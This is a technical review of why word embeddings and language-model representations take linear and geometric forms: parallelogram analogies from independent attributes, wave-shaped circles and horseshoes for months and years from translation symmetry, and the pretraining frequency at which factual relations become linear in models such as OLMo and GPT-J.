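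Many pairs of words never occur together in real text, which complicates the advantage of PMI. Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm, which keeps it from falling below about −4.6. Some such adjustment seems essential. In Karkada and colleagues' comparison, plain PMI solved far fewer analogies than PMI without its negative values, and M* did better than both. Under the attribute model, M* should do slightly worse than PMI, so the order on real text probably reflects how each measure treats rare pairs, whose counts are unreliable and whose logarithms can be extreme.

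The tests are also indirect. They check consequences of independent attributes without measuring whether gender, for example, has the same effect on royal words as on other words in Wikipedia. Even a correct answer may be partly due to a simpler cause. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) cites 2017 work by Rogers and colleagues, which found that scores on such tests depend on how closely related all the words in an analogy are. Queen could be the nearest word partly because few other words are close to king and woman.

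### Noise and missing words

No real table of counts follows the model exactly, so the parallelograms have to survive some noise. Korchinski and colleagues tested whether they do in the model itself, not on Wikipedia, by multiplying each co-occurrence probability by a random factor. This adds an independent random number to each PMI.

The attributes survive the noise because their eigenvalues grow faster with vocabulary size than those of the noise. An attribute's eigenvalue is proportional to the number of words, 2^d, while the largest noise eigenvalue is about 2σ times the square root of that number, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With eight attributes, an attribute of strength 0.5 has an eigenvalue of 141. If σ is 1, so that a typical probability is wrong by a factor of nearly three, the largest noise eigenvalue is only about 32. An attribute of strength 0.1 would still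 be hidden by this noise, because its eigenvalue is 26.

In the simulations, PMI embeddings still did very well on analogies with σ around 1, provided they did not have too many dimensions. Each dimension beyond the number of attributes, d, adds a mode that consists of noise. By a rough estimate, these modes spoil the analogies once the embedding has about 2^(d/2)/σ dimensions, which is only about 16 for eight attributes and a σ of 1.

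The assumption that every combination of attributes is a word is plainly false. A simulation tested how much the result depends on it. The simulation started with 12 attributes, which give 4,096 possible words, and deleted all but a random 15 per cent of them, leaving about 600 words and less than 3 per cent of the original table. It also added a little noise. Analogies still worked very well with 12 or more dimensions.

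Without noise, deleting words from the PMI table cannot distort the parallelograms among the remaining words, because each remaining entry is still a sum over attributes. If the deletion is random and the remaining words far outnumber the attributes, royalty and gender also stay nearly uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so each keeps its own mode. The gaps in real vocabularies are far from random. Most English nouns have no feminine form, for instance, and such gaps could make the modes mix several attributes. Independent noise is also a mild test, because systematic departures from the model, such as a group of words that share a second meaning, could form strong modes of their own.

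### Earlier explanations

Much of the earlier theory starts from an observation that Pennington, Socher and Manning made in 2014 when they introduced GloVe, another word embedding method. They suggested that, for every word w,

p(w | king) / p(w | queen) ≈ p(w | man) / p(w | woman).

Both sides are close to 1 if w is "food", above 1 if w is "he" and below 1 if w is "dress". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved that in a skip-gram embedding that reproduces PMI exactly up to a constant, four words form a parallelogram if and only if these ratios are equal for every w. But the equality is only approximate, and embeddings have too few dimensions to reproduce PMI exactly.

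Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, dealt with both. They modelled text as the trace of a topic vector c that drifts slowly over a sphere. At each step, a word with vector v appears with a probability proportional to exp(c · v). If the word vectors point evenly in all directions, the sum that normalises these probabilities is nearly the same for every topic. Averaging over topics then gives

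PMI(i, j) ≈ v(i) · v(j) / d,

where d is now the number of dimensions of the vectors. This was the first derivation of the link between PMI and inner products for vectors with few dimensions.

The approximation is rough. When Arora and colleagues fitted embeddings to PMI from Wikipedia, the average error was 17 per cent per entry, and the best and second-best answers to an analogy usually differ by less than that. They argue that the embeddings' low dimension removes most of this error. The step from man to king has to fit tens of thousands of equations, one for each word in the vocabulary, with only a few hundred unknowns, so errors that vary from word to word largely average out. They prove that the relative error shrinks by a factor of √(d/n) for n words and d dimensions, which makes it about 15 times smaller with their 68,430 words and 300 dimensions.

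Korchinski and colleagues object that perfect spherical symmetry would give the PMI table d equal eigenvalues, but in real text the eigenvalues vary widely. They also find it implausible that the geometry of meaning would be unrelated to the attributes, since the leading modes clearly have meanings. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite separate evidence from 2017 that skip-gram vectors are not spread evenly across directions.

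The objection is strong against the idea that word vectors point in random directions, but weaker against the noise argument. The theorem only requires that the smallest singular value of the matrix of word vectors is not too far below the average. Arora and colleagues measured a smallest value of 11 and a root-mean-square average of 34.3. Eigenvalues are the squares of singular values, so the average eigenvalue was almost ten times the smallest, which the theorem allows. The larger gap in their account is that it assumes the ratios are approximately equal without explaining why. In the attribute model, they are approximately equal because king and queen share every factor except gender, so the shared factors cancel in their ratio, and the same happens for man and woman.

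In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) say that two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to appear around them. The analogy holds if the words found near both man and queen are distributed like those found near both woman and king. They show that the vector for queen equals king − man + woman plus error terms, one for an imperfect paraphrase and others for statistical dependence within each pair. The dependence terms of the two pairs have opposite signs, so when the pairs have similar dependence, these terms mostly cancel. So does the constant by which skip-gram's inner products differ from PMI, which is why it doesn't disturb analogies.

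This avoids any assumption about the directions of word vectors. However, the PMI equation is an identity that holds for any four words, so the explanation depends entirely on why the errors should be small. Allen and Hospedales illustrate this with king and queen in one small corpus, and Ethayarajh and colleagues object that systematic evidence is missing.

Their own theorem states the parallelogram as a condition on the co-occurrence shifted PMI of word pairs, defined as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y). Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as this value rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so king and man must have the same value as queen and woman, and king and queen the same value as man and woman. The four vectors must also lie in a plane. Allen and Hospedales had criticised the theory for treating equal opposite sides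 as sufficient, which they are not in more than two dimensions. The revised paper states the plane condition explicitly.

On Wikipedia, this quantity varied little among pairs of common countries and capitals, where 95.4 per cent of analogies worked, and a great deal among pairs of countries and currencies, where 9.2 per cent did. Ethayarajh and colleagues divide the test into 14 families, across which the correlation between this variance and accuracy was −0.70. The quantity itself had a correlation of about 0.5 in size with actual distances between words, so it accounts for only a quarter of their variation. The assumptions are also strict, because the embedding must reproduce PMI exactly and each word's two skip-gram vectors must be the same up to a common scale. Together these conditions rule out negative eigenvalues, which real PMI tables have. Allen and Hospedales raise this objection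 to a similar assumption in *RAND-WALK*.

### Several senses, and attributes within attributes

The attribute model fails for a word with several senses, because the word's co-occurrence ratio is an average over its senses, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Suppose that half the uses of "bank" refer to money and half to rivers, and that "loan" has a ratio of 4 with the first sense and 0.1 with the second. The ratio for "bank" is then 2.05, with a logarithm of 0.72, while the logarithms for the two senses average −0.46. No single list of attributes gives the right values for every neighbour. Korchinski and colleagues name this as a limitation. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who reach a similar conclusion from their theorem, expect "open is to closed as high is to low" to fail because all four words have many meanings, even though the analogy makes sense to a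 person.

Attributes can also depend on one another. A dog has a breed, but a king or a verb does not. Korchinski and colleagues partly address this by adding a third, neutral value for words to which an attribute does not apply, and calculate that the main modes hardly change. They leave hierarchies, in which one attribute determines which others are relevant, to future work. If gender had a stronger effect on which words appear near royal words than on which appear near other words, the PMI would again contain a term that depends on royalty and gender together. The step from king to queen would then be longer than the step from man to woman, so the four words would no longer form a parallelogram.

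Independence also constrains only how attributes combine. If the twelve months were values of one attribute, the steps between them would be the same whatever values the other attributes took. But the model allows any table of co-occurrences among the twelve months, so it does not imply that they form a circle.

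## The case that symmetry in the statistics produces circles, curves and maps

The attribute model does not specify how the values of a single attribute, such as the twelve months, are arranged. Karkada and colleagues derive the arrangement from a symmetry in the statistics: the association between two months, or two years, depends mainly on the gap between them. They prove that embeddings of words with this property consist of sines and cosines. The embeddings look like a circle if the underlying scale wraps around, as months do, a curve if it does not, as with years, and a map if it has two dimensions.

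### Gaps between dates

The months occupy a block of 12 rows and 12 columns in M*. Karkada and colleagues found that the entries in this block are nearly constant along each diagonal. For instance, the entry for January and February is about the same as the entry for November and December. The average entry falls steadily as the gap between months grows from one month to six, and individual entries stay fairly close to the average for their gap. The average entry for pairs of years also falls as the gap grows, but years don't wrap around as months do from December to January.

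They call this property translation symmetry. If each word i has a position x(i), such as a date, then

M*(i,j) = C(distance between x(i) and x(j)),

where the function C is the kernel. The symmetry concerns the ratio to chance and not the raw counts, so writers may mention 1990 far more often than 1790 without breaking it.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured how closely the months follow the rule in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They replaced every entry in the months' block with the average for its gap, and these averages accounted for 87 per cent of the variation among the entries. Some of the remaining 13 per cent is probably noise in the counts, because their corpus, text8, holds only 17 million words of Wikipedia, in which each month occurs about 3,000 times.

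### Why the eigenmodes are waves

If the symmetry were exact, each row of the months' block would be the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Such a matrix is circulant, and all circulant matrices of the same size have the same eigenvectors.

To see why, number the months from 0 to 11 and take the pattern cos(θj), where θ = 2πk/12, so that the pattern completes k cycles in a year. Multiplying row i of the block by this pattern gives

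Σⱼ C(j − i) cos(θj) = Σ_d C(d) cos(θ(i + d)) = cos(θi) Σ_d C(d) cos(θd).

The first step replaces j with i + d, which is allowed because going around the calendar covers the same months from any starting month. The second step expands the cosine of a sum. The resulting sine terms cancel because the kernel has the same value d months forwards as d months backwards.

The pattern comes back unchanged apart from a constant factor, so it is an eigenvector. The factor is its eigenvalue:

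λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12).

This sum is the discrete Fourier transform of the kernel, which measures how much of a wave with k cycles the kernel contains. The sine with k cycles is also an eigenvector and has the same eigenvalue. With the usual scaling by the square root of the eigenvalue, month m has the coordinates

√(λₖ/6) cos(2πkm/12) and √(λₖ/6) sin(2πkm/12)

for each k from 1 to 5. The wave with six cycles merely alternates between +1 and −1 and supplies a single coordinate. The constant pattern, k = 0, disappears when the average is subtracted.

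The symmetry alone therefore determines the waves, and the kernel sets only their amplitudes. Because the sine and cosine of a given frequency k have equal amplitudes, plotting them against each other puts the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart when k is 1. Saxe and colleagues had found the same waves in a network trained on an artificial ring. Karkada and colleagues add evidence that the statistics of ordinary text contain such a ring.

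### The months in numbers

In the Wikipedia counts, the kernel for months is close to an exponential, exp(−Δx/σ), where Δx is the gap between two months and σ sets how quickly the association fades. "January" in a passage about April may refer to the previous January, the next one, or a more distant one. Karkada and colleagues therefore sum the exponential over all these possible gaps, which makes the kernel periodic.

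They measure the year on a scale of length 2. A σ of 0.5 is then a quarter of a year, so each of the exponentials shrinks by a factor of e every three months. The kernel has these values:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The formula for the amplitudes is simplest in the continuum limit, where the year is divided into ever more dates. The squared amplitude of the wave with n cycles is then

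aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

The table below gives the values for σ = 0.5. Each share of the variance is the total for the sine and cosine, and the last column gives the same calculation for exactly twelve months.

| Cycles per year | Squared amplitude | Share of variance | Share with 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 54% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.092 | 17% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.043 | 8% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 5% | 7% |

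A plot of the top two principal components shows only the waves with one cycle a year, so it looks like a clean circle. The third component belongs to the next pair, which has two cycles a year. It rises and falls twice as the months go once around the circle, with a height a little over half the circle's radius. This bends the ring into a saddle, like the edge of a Pringles crisp, and further components add finer ripples.

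The flat picture always leaves out a good deal, because the exponential has a sharp peak at a gap of zero and reproducing that peak takes many high-frequency waves. In the continuum limit, a larger σ raises the share of the first pair, but never above 6/π², or about 61 per cent.

Karkada and colleagues found both the circle and the saddle in word embeddings built from the eigenmodes of their full Wikipedia table. Storan and colleagues used only the months' block and measured how well the embeddings fit the theory. Successive months were typically 31 degrees apart in the plane of the first two components and 66 degrees apart in the plane of the next two, where the theory predicts 30 and 60. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96 over the first four components, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names. The eigenvalues fit less well, at 2.17 and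 1.59 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second, whereas exact symmetry would make each pair equal. Since the predictions and the embeddings came from the same 144 numbers, this test mainly shows how nearly circulant the block is.

An embedding can contain both the waves and parallelograms. Karkada and colleagues worked out a model in which every word has a season and several yes-or-no attributes, all of which affect its co-occurrence ratios independently. The PMI is then the sum of a seasonal term and one term for each attribute. Every mode with a nonzero eigenvalue, apart from the constant one, involves either the season or a single attribute, so the circle and the parallelogram lie in separate dimensions.

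### Timelines with two ends

Years don't wrap around. The first and last years of a period have neighbours on only one side, so the block is no longer circulant and the proof for the months fails. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for the exponential kernel by taking advantage of one of its special properties. If f(x) = exp(−|x|/σ), then f − σ²f″ is zero everywhere except at x = 0. Applying the same operation to both sides of the eigenvector equation reduces it to

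φ″ = −k²φ, with eigenvalue λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²).

The solutions are again sines and cosines, apart from a constant that centring adds to the cosines. The ends determine which values of k are possible. If the period runs from x = −1 to x = 1, the conditions are

tan k = −σk for the sines and tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines.

On a ring, k would be π, 2π, 3π and so on, so that every wave fits a whole number of times. On a line the values fall in between. For σ = 0.5, the same value as for the months, the solutions are:

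| Component | Type | Cycles from first year to last | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sine | 0.73 | 35% |
| 2 | Cosine | 1.11 | 20% |
| 3 | Sine | 1.62 | 11% |
| 4 | Cosine | 2.06 | 7% |

No two components have the same frequency or amplitude, so no pair forms a circle. The first component rises through most of the period. The second has the same value at both ends and the opposite sign in the middle. Plotted against each other, the two form a horseshoe. Its early and late ends bend towards each other, but this does not mean that writers connect 1700 with 2020. Further components separate the ends.

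The first component also turns back near each end. For the years 1700 to 2020 and σ = 0.5, it peaks at about 1970, so 2020 would lie closer to the middle than 1970 does. Reading the component as a timeline would put the most recent years in the wrong order.

Statisticians knew this curve long before language models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They defined the distance between two members as roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed, and the similarity as an exponential of that distance. Multidimensional scaling then placed the members on two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain the shape, they solved the equations for politicians evenly spaced along a line from left to right. Apart from the choice of scale, their conditions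 on the frequencies are identical to those Karkada and colleagues later derived for calendar years. The 2008 paper also mentions horseshoes in data from archaeology, ecology and psychology.

This history makes the open loop weak evidence for any particular theory of embeddings. Diaconis and colleagues note that their matrix belongs to a class whose first eigenvector can always be chosen to rise steadily and whose second can be chosen to have a single peak, and that such a pair always gives a horseshoe. The later components are more informative because their frequencies and amplitudes depend on the form of the kernel.

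### Lissajous curves

One of Karkada and colleagues' new predictions concerns these later components. If every component is a wave, plotting any two against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates from side to side at one frequency and up and down at another. The theory specifies the frequencies, phases and amplitudes of each curve. Its one important free parameter is σ, which they fitted to the co-occurrence counts, not to the embeddings.

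They tested this on Wikipedia word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020, and the plots closely resembled the predicted curves. Twelve months are too few points for a detailed curve, so they also treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words and computed embeddings for all 365 dates. These followed the curves predicted for a ring. The comparisons are visual, but they cover several pairs of components, which makes them a much stricter test than checking for a single loop.

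The curves for years depart from the prediction around the First and Second World Wars, where they have small kinks. Wikipedia has so many articles on those wars that the statistics for the war years differ from those for other years, which weakly breaks the symmetry and bends the curves there.

### Reading a date or place with a linear probe

Karkada and colleagues also predict how well a linear probe can read a position from the first r principal components. Each component is a wave, so the best probe adds up the available waves to approximate the position. For dates on a ring, the position climbs steadily through the year and then jumps back to its starting value. The cosines contribute nothing to this sawtooth, and the sine with n cycles accounts for 6/(π²n²) of its variation, which is 61 per cent for n = 1, 15 per cent for n = 2 and 7 per cent for n = 3.

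The first N frequencies leave about 6/(π²N) of the total variance unexplained. They use r = 2N components, so the squared error is about 1.2/r of that variance. In D dimensions, r components reach frequencies only up to roughly r^(1/D), and the squared error falls as r^(−1/D). Halving the squared error takes twice as many components for a date (D = 1) and four times as many for a place on a map (D = 2). The typical error, measured in years or kilometres, is the square root of the squared error, so it falls more slowly.

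The theorem assumes that words are evenly spaced on a scale that wraps around in every direction, and that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues tested the predicted rate on the embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and scored it on 60 others. They report that the error on the fitted years fell at this rate as they added components. The error on the other years rose to a sharp peak at 60 components, where the probe has as many weights as examples, but a penalty on large weights removed the peak.

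The agreement is a little surprising, because years do not wrap around and their positions have no jump to reproduce. In the open-ended model with σ = 0.5, the first component alone would account for 92 per cent of the variation in the date, and the unexplained share would then fall roughly as 1/r³. If the error in real embeddings falls only as 1/r, something other than missing high frequencies must limit the probe, perhaps other information about each year mixed into the same components. The error on fitted years is also a lenient measure, since 60 weights can fit 60 years exactly whatever the components contain. The test is therefore better evidence that each extra component improves the probe's estimate than it is for the exact rate. Nobody has yet tested the rate for maps.

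### Maps

If places formed a regular grid, the same argument would give waves in two directions. Real places are unevenly spaced and the equations have no neat solution, but a computer can find the eigenmodes of any set of distances.

Karkada and colleagues did this for the 48 contiguous US states. They computed the distance d between the centres of every pair of states in degrees of latitude and longitude, correcting for the shorter length of a degree of longitude. They then set the co-occurrence strength to 10 exp(−d/20). They chose 10 and 20 by eye and say that the modes hardly depend on them. The strongest modes vary slowly across the country, and weaker ones alternate over shorter distances. The leading components of Wikipedia word embeddings show similar patterns when plotted on a map, and the patterns are clearer when the embeddings have few dimensions. The inner products between states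 reflect mainly geography, but also other information.

The theory predicts a curved map. In a simulated 31 by 31 grid of places, the leading components preserve the layout of the middle but distort the edges, and a slice through the map has the same horseshoe shape as a timeline. A linear probe can flatten the map by using more components. The curvature may partly explain why *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found that longitude seemed to be represented non-linearly in a language model's final-layer embeddings. Longitude also wraps around the globe, so a single straight direction could never represent all of it.

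*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests a larger set of places, the 39,585 that Gurnee and Tegmark had used for language models. It represents each place by averaging the embeddings of the words in its name. Linear probes predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the embedding. For 37,539 historical figures, the R² for the year of death was 0.42 to 0.57. Word associations alone therefore contain a rough map and a rough timeline, as researchers had already found with smaller sets of cities.

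However, Barenholtz found that the probes ordered places poorly within each country and people poorly within each century. He attributes the probes' success to vocabulary that a whole country or period shares, such as its language and institutions. If this is right, co-occurrence changes abruptly at a border, whereas translation symmetry requires it to depend only on distance. But the symmetric theory also predicts poor detail, because fine distinctions depend on weak, high-frequency modes and the error for maps falls slowly. Comparing pairs of towns the same distance apart, some within one country and some across a border, would help distinguish the two explanations.

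### Which waves are strongest

The proof that the modes are waves works for any kernel that depends only on distance, but which waves come first depends on the kernel. Slow waves come first for months and years because the association between two months or two years fades smoothly as the gap grows.

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to a wide range of symmetries and applied it to the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach, treating the sequence of chords as text. Two chords keep almost the same association when both move up or down the scale together, or when both are inverted, which turns major chords into minor ones. Averaging over these symmetries preserved 82 per cent of the variation in M*, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near this figure.

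The strongest pair of components again arranges the major chords in a circle, but in the order of the circle of fifths, where C lies next to G and F. The wave behind this order completes five cycles as the chords rise through one octave in semitones. This order arises because chords a fifth apart tend to occur close together in the chorales, while chords a semitone apart do not. Predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

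Numbers also deviate from the slow-first order. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999 have peaks at waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The peaks appeared in every pretrained model in the study, including classical word embeddings, and also when the researchers replaced each number's vector with its frequency in the training text. How common a number is therefore follows a pattern that repeats every ten, so the peaks alone cannot show whether the association between two numbers depends on their difference.

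### Where real text departs from the symmetry

The main exception among the months is "May", because "may" is also a verb. In text8, "may" occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as any other month. When Storan and colleagues kept only the 3,129 occurrences next to a number or another month, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.90 to 0.96.

The diagonal of the months' block, which records how often each month occurs near itself, does not fit the exponential either. Karkada and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every diagonal entry adds that amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors and their order unchanged. The circle therefore remains, but the relative sizes of the eigenvalues change. In the twelve-month example, raising the diagonal by 0.5 would reduce the first pair's share from 56 to 38 per cent.

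Wikipedia's M* also has negative eigenvalues, although the main version of the theory assumes there are none. In a model with two vectors per word, like word2vec, a mode with an eigenvalue of −2 is as large in the word vectors as one with +2, and the second set of vectors carries the minus sign. The geometry therefore depends on the absolute values of the eigenvalues of the whole table. Karkada and colleagues split M* into a positive and a negative part and found that the entries for months and years depend mainly on the gap in both parts, so the waves are still the right patterns.

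Some texts lack the symmetry. Storan and colleagues looked for it in the names of stars and constellations, where the relevant distance is the angle between two objects in the sky. On a sphere, the counterparts of sines and cosines are spherical harmonics, and the three that vary most slowly place the objects on a globe. In text8, the association between two names had practically no correlation with their closeness in the sky (0.01), because the words mostly occurred in other senses. Only four of 24 astronomy books showed a significant correlation. Embeddings of 39 objects from those four books gave a rough globe, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled ones. Choosing books for this correlation favours the result, though the researchers note that the correlation does not guarantee a globe. In simulations with the same kernel, corpora of this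 size usually gave a similar match, and larger ones gave a better one.

The proofs also assume that the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, which could mean many thousands for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. A smaller embedding keeps only the few hundred strongest modes, and a wave confined to the names of the twelve months would be too weak to be among them. The circle of months can therefore appear in such an embedding only if many other words also follow the seasons.

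## The case that frequency decides whether a relation becomes linear

Theories of word embeddings predict their geometry from co-occurrence ratios, and a pair that occurs 20 times can have the same ratio as one that occurs 20,000 times. But Ethayarajh and colleagues note that, in practice, linear analogies in word embeddings mostly hold for frequent pairs. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in small open-weight language models. A relation such as country to capital tends to become linear once its pairs have occurred together a thousand or more times in the training text.

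### From subject to object in one step

When a language model completes "Miles Davis plays the", the representation of "Davis" passes through many nonlinear layers before the model predicts "trumpet". A linear relational embedding (LRE) approximates those layers with one matrix and one constant vector. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how to extract an LRE from the model itself.

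Let s be the representation of the subject's last token at a middle layer. Let o be the final-layer representation from which the model predicts the first token of the object. For a given prompt, o is a function F of s. The Jacobian J of this function is a table of slopes, which give the rate at which each entry of o changes with each entry of s. Close to a particular subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s₀)(s − s₀).

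The right-hand side is a matrix times s plus a constant, F(s₀) − J(s₀)s₀. Both depend on the choice of s₀, so Hernandez and colleagues compute them for eight examples of the relation and take the averages, W and b. The LRE is then

LRE(s) = βWs + b.

The factor β, usually greater than 1, compensates for slopes that come out too shallow because the model rescales its representations between layers.

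If βW were the identity matrix, the LRE would add the same vector to every subject, as in the parallelograms of word analogies. Hernandez and colleagues tested this simpler version in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and it matched the model's predictions less often than the full LRE did. A relation can therefore be linear in this sense without forming parallelograms.

They score an LRE in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the model predict the same first token. Causality measures whether the LRE can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they take the final representation o′ for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and solve for the change in s that should produce it:

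Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

They add Δs to the representation of Miles Davis and let the model finish its computation. The edit succeeds if the model now predicts "guitar". They compute Δs with an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W, because the weak ones would dominate a full inverse.

Faithfulness in GPT-J was above 60 per cent for almost half of the 47 relations tested. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method tried had a faithfulness above 6 per cent for that relation, so missing knowledge does not explain all the failures.

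### Counting pairs during training

Merullo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training text. They started with 25 factual relations from the same collection, which contain 10,488 different subjects and objects. They dropped one relation because 74 per cent of its answers were "Antarctica".

Merullo and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, which have about 1 and 7 billion parameters. OLMo's developers publish the training data in a form that lets others reconstruct the order in which the model saw it. The researchers could therefore count exactly how often each subject and object had appeared together in a training sequence by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to about 2 trillion. They could not do this for GPT-J, so they counted the documents in its whole training corpus that contain both terms. On OLMo's data, the two counts have a correlation of 0.99,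 although document counts run slightly high.

These are raw counts over long stretches of text. Unlike the co-occurrence ratio, they don't correct for chance, and they can include text that doesn't state the fact.

Merullo and colleagues mainly report causality because faithfulness can be misleading early in training, when a model may predict the same word for every subject and an LRE can easily reproduce that output.

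### The thresholds

A relation's causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times its subject-object pairs co-occurred (0.82) than with the frequency of its subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59). Merullo and colleagues regard an average causality above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear. Average causality exceeded that level above roughly 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, though some relations were linear at lower counts. The larger models seem to need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

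Each threshold applies to the average frequency over a relation's pairs, so each fact doesn't need to appear 1,000 times in the training data. A few very common pairs can dominate the average.

The stage of training made little difference. At the first checkpoint, OLMo-7B had been trained on only 2 per cent of its data. A pair that occurs at a steady rate and has 1,000 co-occurrences by then will have almost 50,000 by the end. Relations this common already had high causality at the first checkpoint, so a relation can become linear early in training.

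A relation can also become linear before the model reliably recalls the facts. At one stage of training, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality of 65 per cent, while the model answered only 42 per cent of the questions correctly, given five examples in the prompt. LREs also worked about as well when fitted to eight examples that the model got wrong. By the end of training, causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average.

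### Stars and their constellations

The star-constellation relation is an exception to the link between accuracy and linearity. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but causality, a measure of linearity, was only 44 per cent. On average, a star and its constellation had occurred together about 21 times in the training data. This fits the claim that rare relations do not become linear, but it does not explain how the model recalls the answers. Merullo and colleagues found a similar gap for only one other relation, between products and the companies that make them.

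The names of the stars may be part of the answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) examined what a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, associates with each subject. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the strongest associations included machining and manufacturing, since CNC refers to computer-controlled machine tools. But "Cnc" is also the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. A model that has learned the abbreviations of the 88 constellations could answer correctly without knowing anything about the star. In that case, the number of times "rho01 Cnc" appears with "Cancer" would be a poor measure of the data the model had learned from. This cannot explain every correct answer, because the collection also includes stars such as Arcturus, whose names give no such clue.

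The relation also looks much more linear under a different measure. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, fitted a linear map by regression and measured how much closer the map brought the direction of the subject's representation to that of the object. Constellations scored 0.92, close to the countries of landmarks (0.94) and well above chief executives (0.62). A map could score well by pointing towards constellations in general. A causality edit is more demanding because it has to replace one particular constellation with another.

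### From geometry back to the corpus

If frequency affects linearity, a model's geometry should contain clues about its training text. This would be useful for models whose developers release the weights but not the data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a term's frequency from LRE scores such as faithfulness and causality. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true frequency.

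On relations left out of the fitting, the forest correctly predicted the frequency of objects in OLMo-7B's data about 70 per cent of the time, about 30 points better than a forest that used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. The average error was a factor of about 8 for the forest with the LRE scores, compared with 67 for the one without them.

They then fitted the forest on one model and tested it on the other, after adjusting for the amount of training data:

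| Estimated count | Fitted on | Tested on | LRE scores | Answer probabilities | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The uncertainties range from 7 to 17 points, so only the first row shows a clear advantage. For pairs, guessing the average is hard to beat because most pair counts are similar.

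Pair counts had the strongest correlation with causality, yet they are the counts that the forest recovers least accurately, which is a little awkward for the main claim. The two results are compatible because the correlation compares averages over whole relations, while the forest estimates counts for individual facts. Those estimates can be very unstable. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the forest estimated 5,826 occurrences when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

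### A derivation of linearity without counts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives linearity from next-token prediction, with an argument that does not depend on the number of examples. As in the attribute model of analogies, each token stands for a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. The model assigns a vector f to each context and a vector g to each token, and the probability of a token given a context is proportional to exp(f · g).

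For any context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of king against queen are therefore

ln(p(king) / p(queen)) = f · (g(king) − g(queen)).

Suppose that, across a set of contexts, the log-odds of man against woman always equal those of king against queen. Then the step from queen to king and the step from woman to man have the same inner product with the vector of every such context, so the two steps are identical within the space that those vectors span. Jiang and colleagues call this condition log-odds matching and consider it too strict for real language, although it holds if the concepts are independent.

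Their second argument concerns contexts that do determine the next word's gender. If the next word must be male, the probability of "queen" should be zero, but the formula can only approach zero as the inner products grow without limit. Learning these probabilities resembles training a classifier to separate male contexts from female ones. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such a problem converges to the direction that separates the two sides by the widest margin. In a simplified version with one concept at a time, all pairs of tokens that differ only in gender share the same two contexts, so the step from the male token to the female one ends up pointing in the same direction for every pair.

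In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies, the steps for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, where the step between French and Spanish sentences aligned best with the steps between related pairs of tokens, though much less closely than in the simulations.

Merullo and colleagues describe log-odds matching as a condition on frequency, but it restricts the ratios of probabilities and sets no minimum number of examples, so a rare concept can satisfy it as well as a common one. Frequency could still affect how close training gets to the solution, because training adjusts the vectors for a rare pair less often. This would explain why linearity increases with the count, but not why the threshold would be near 1,000 in one model and 4,000 in another.

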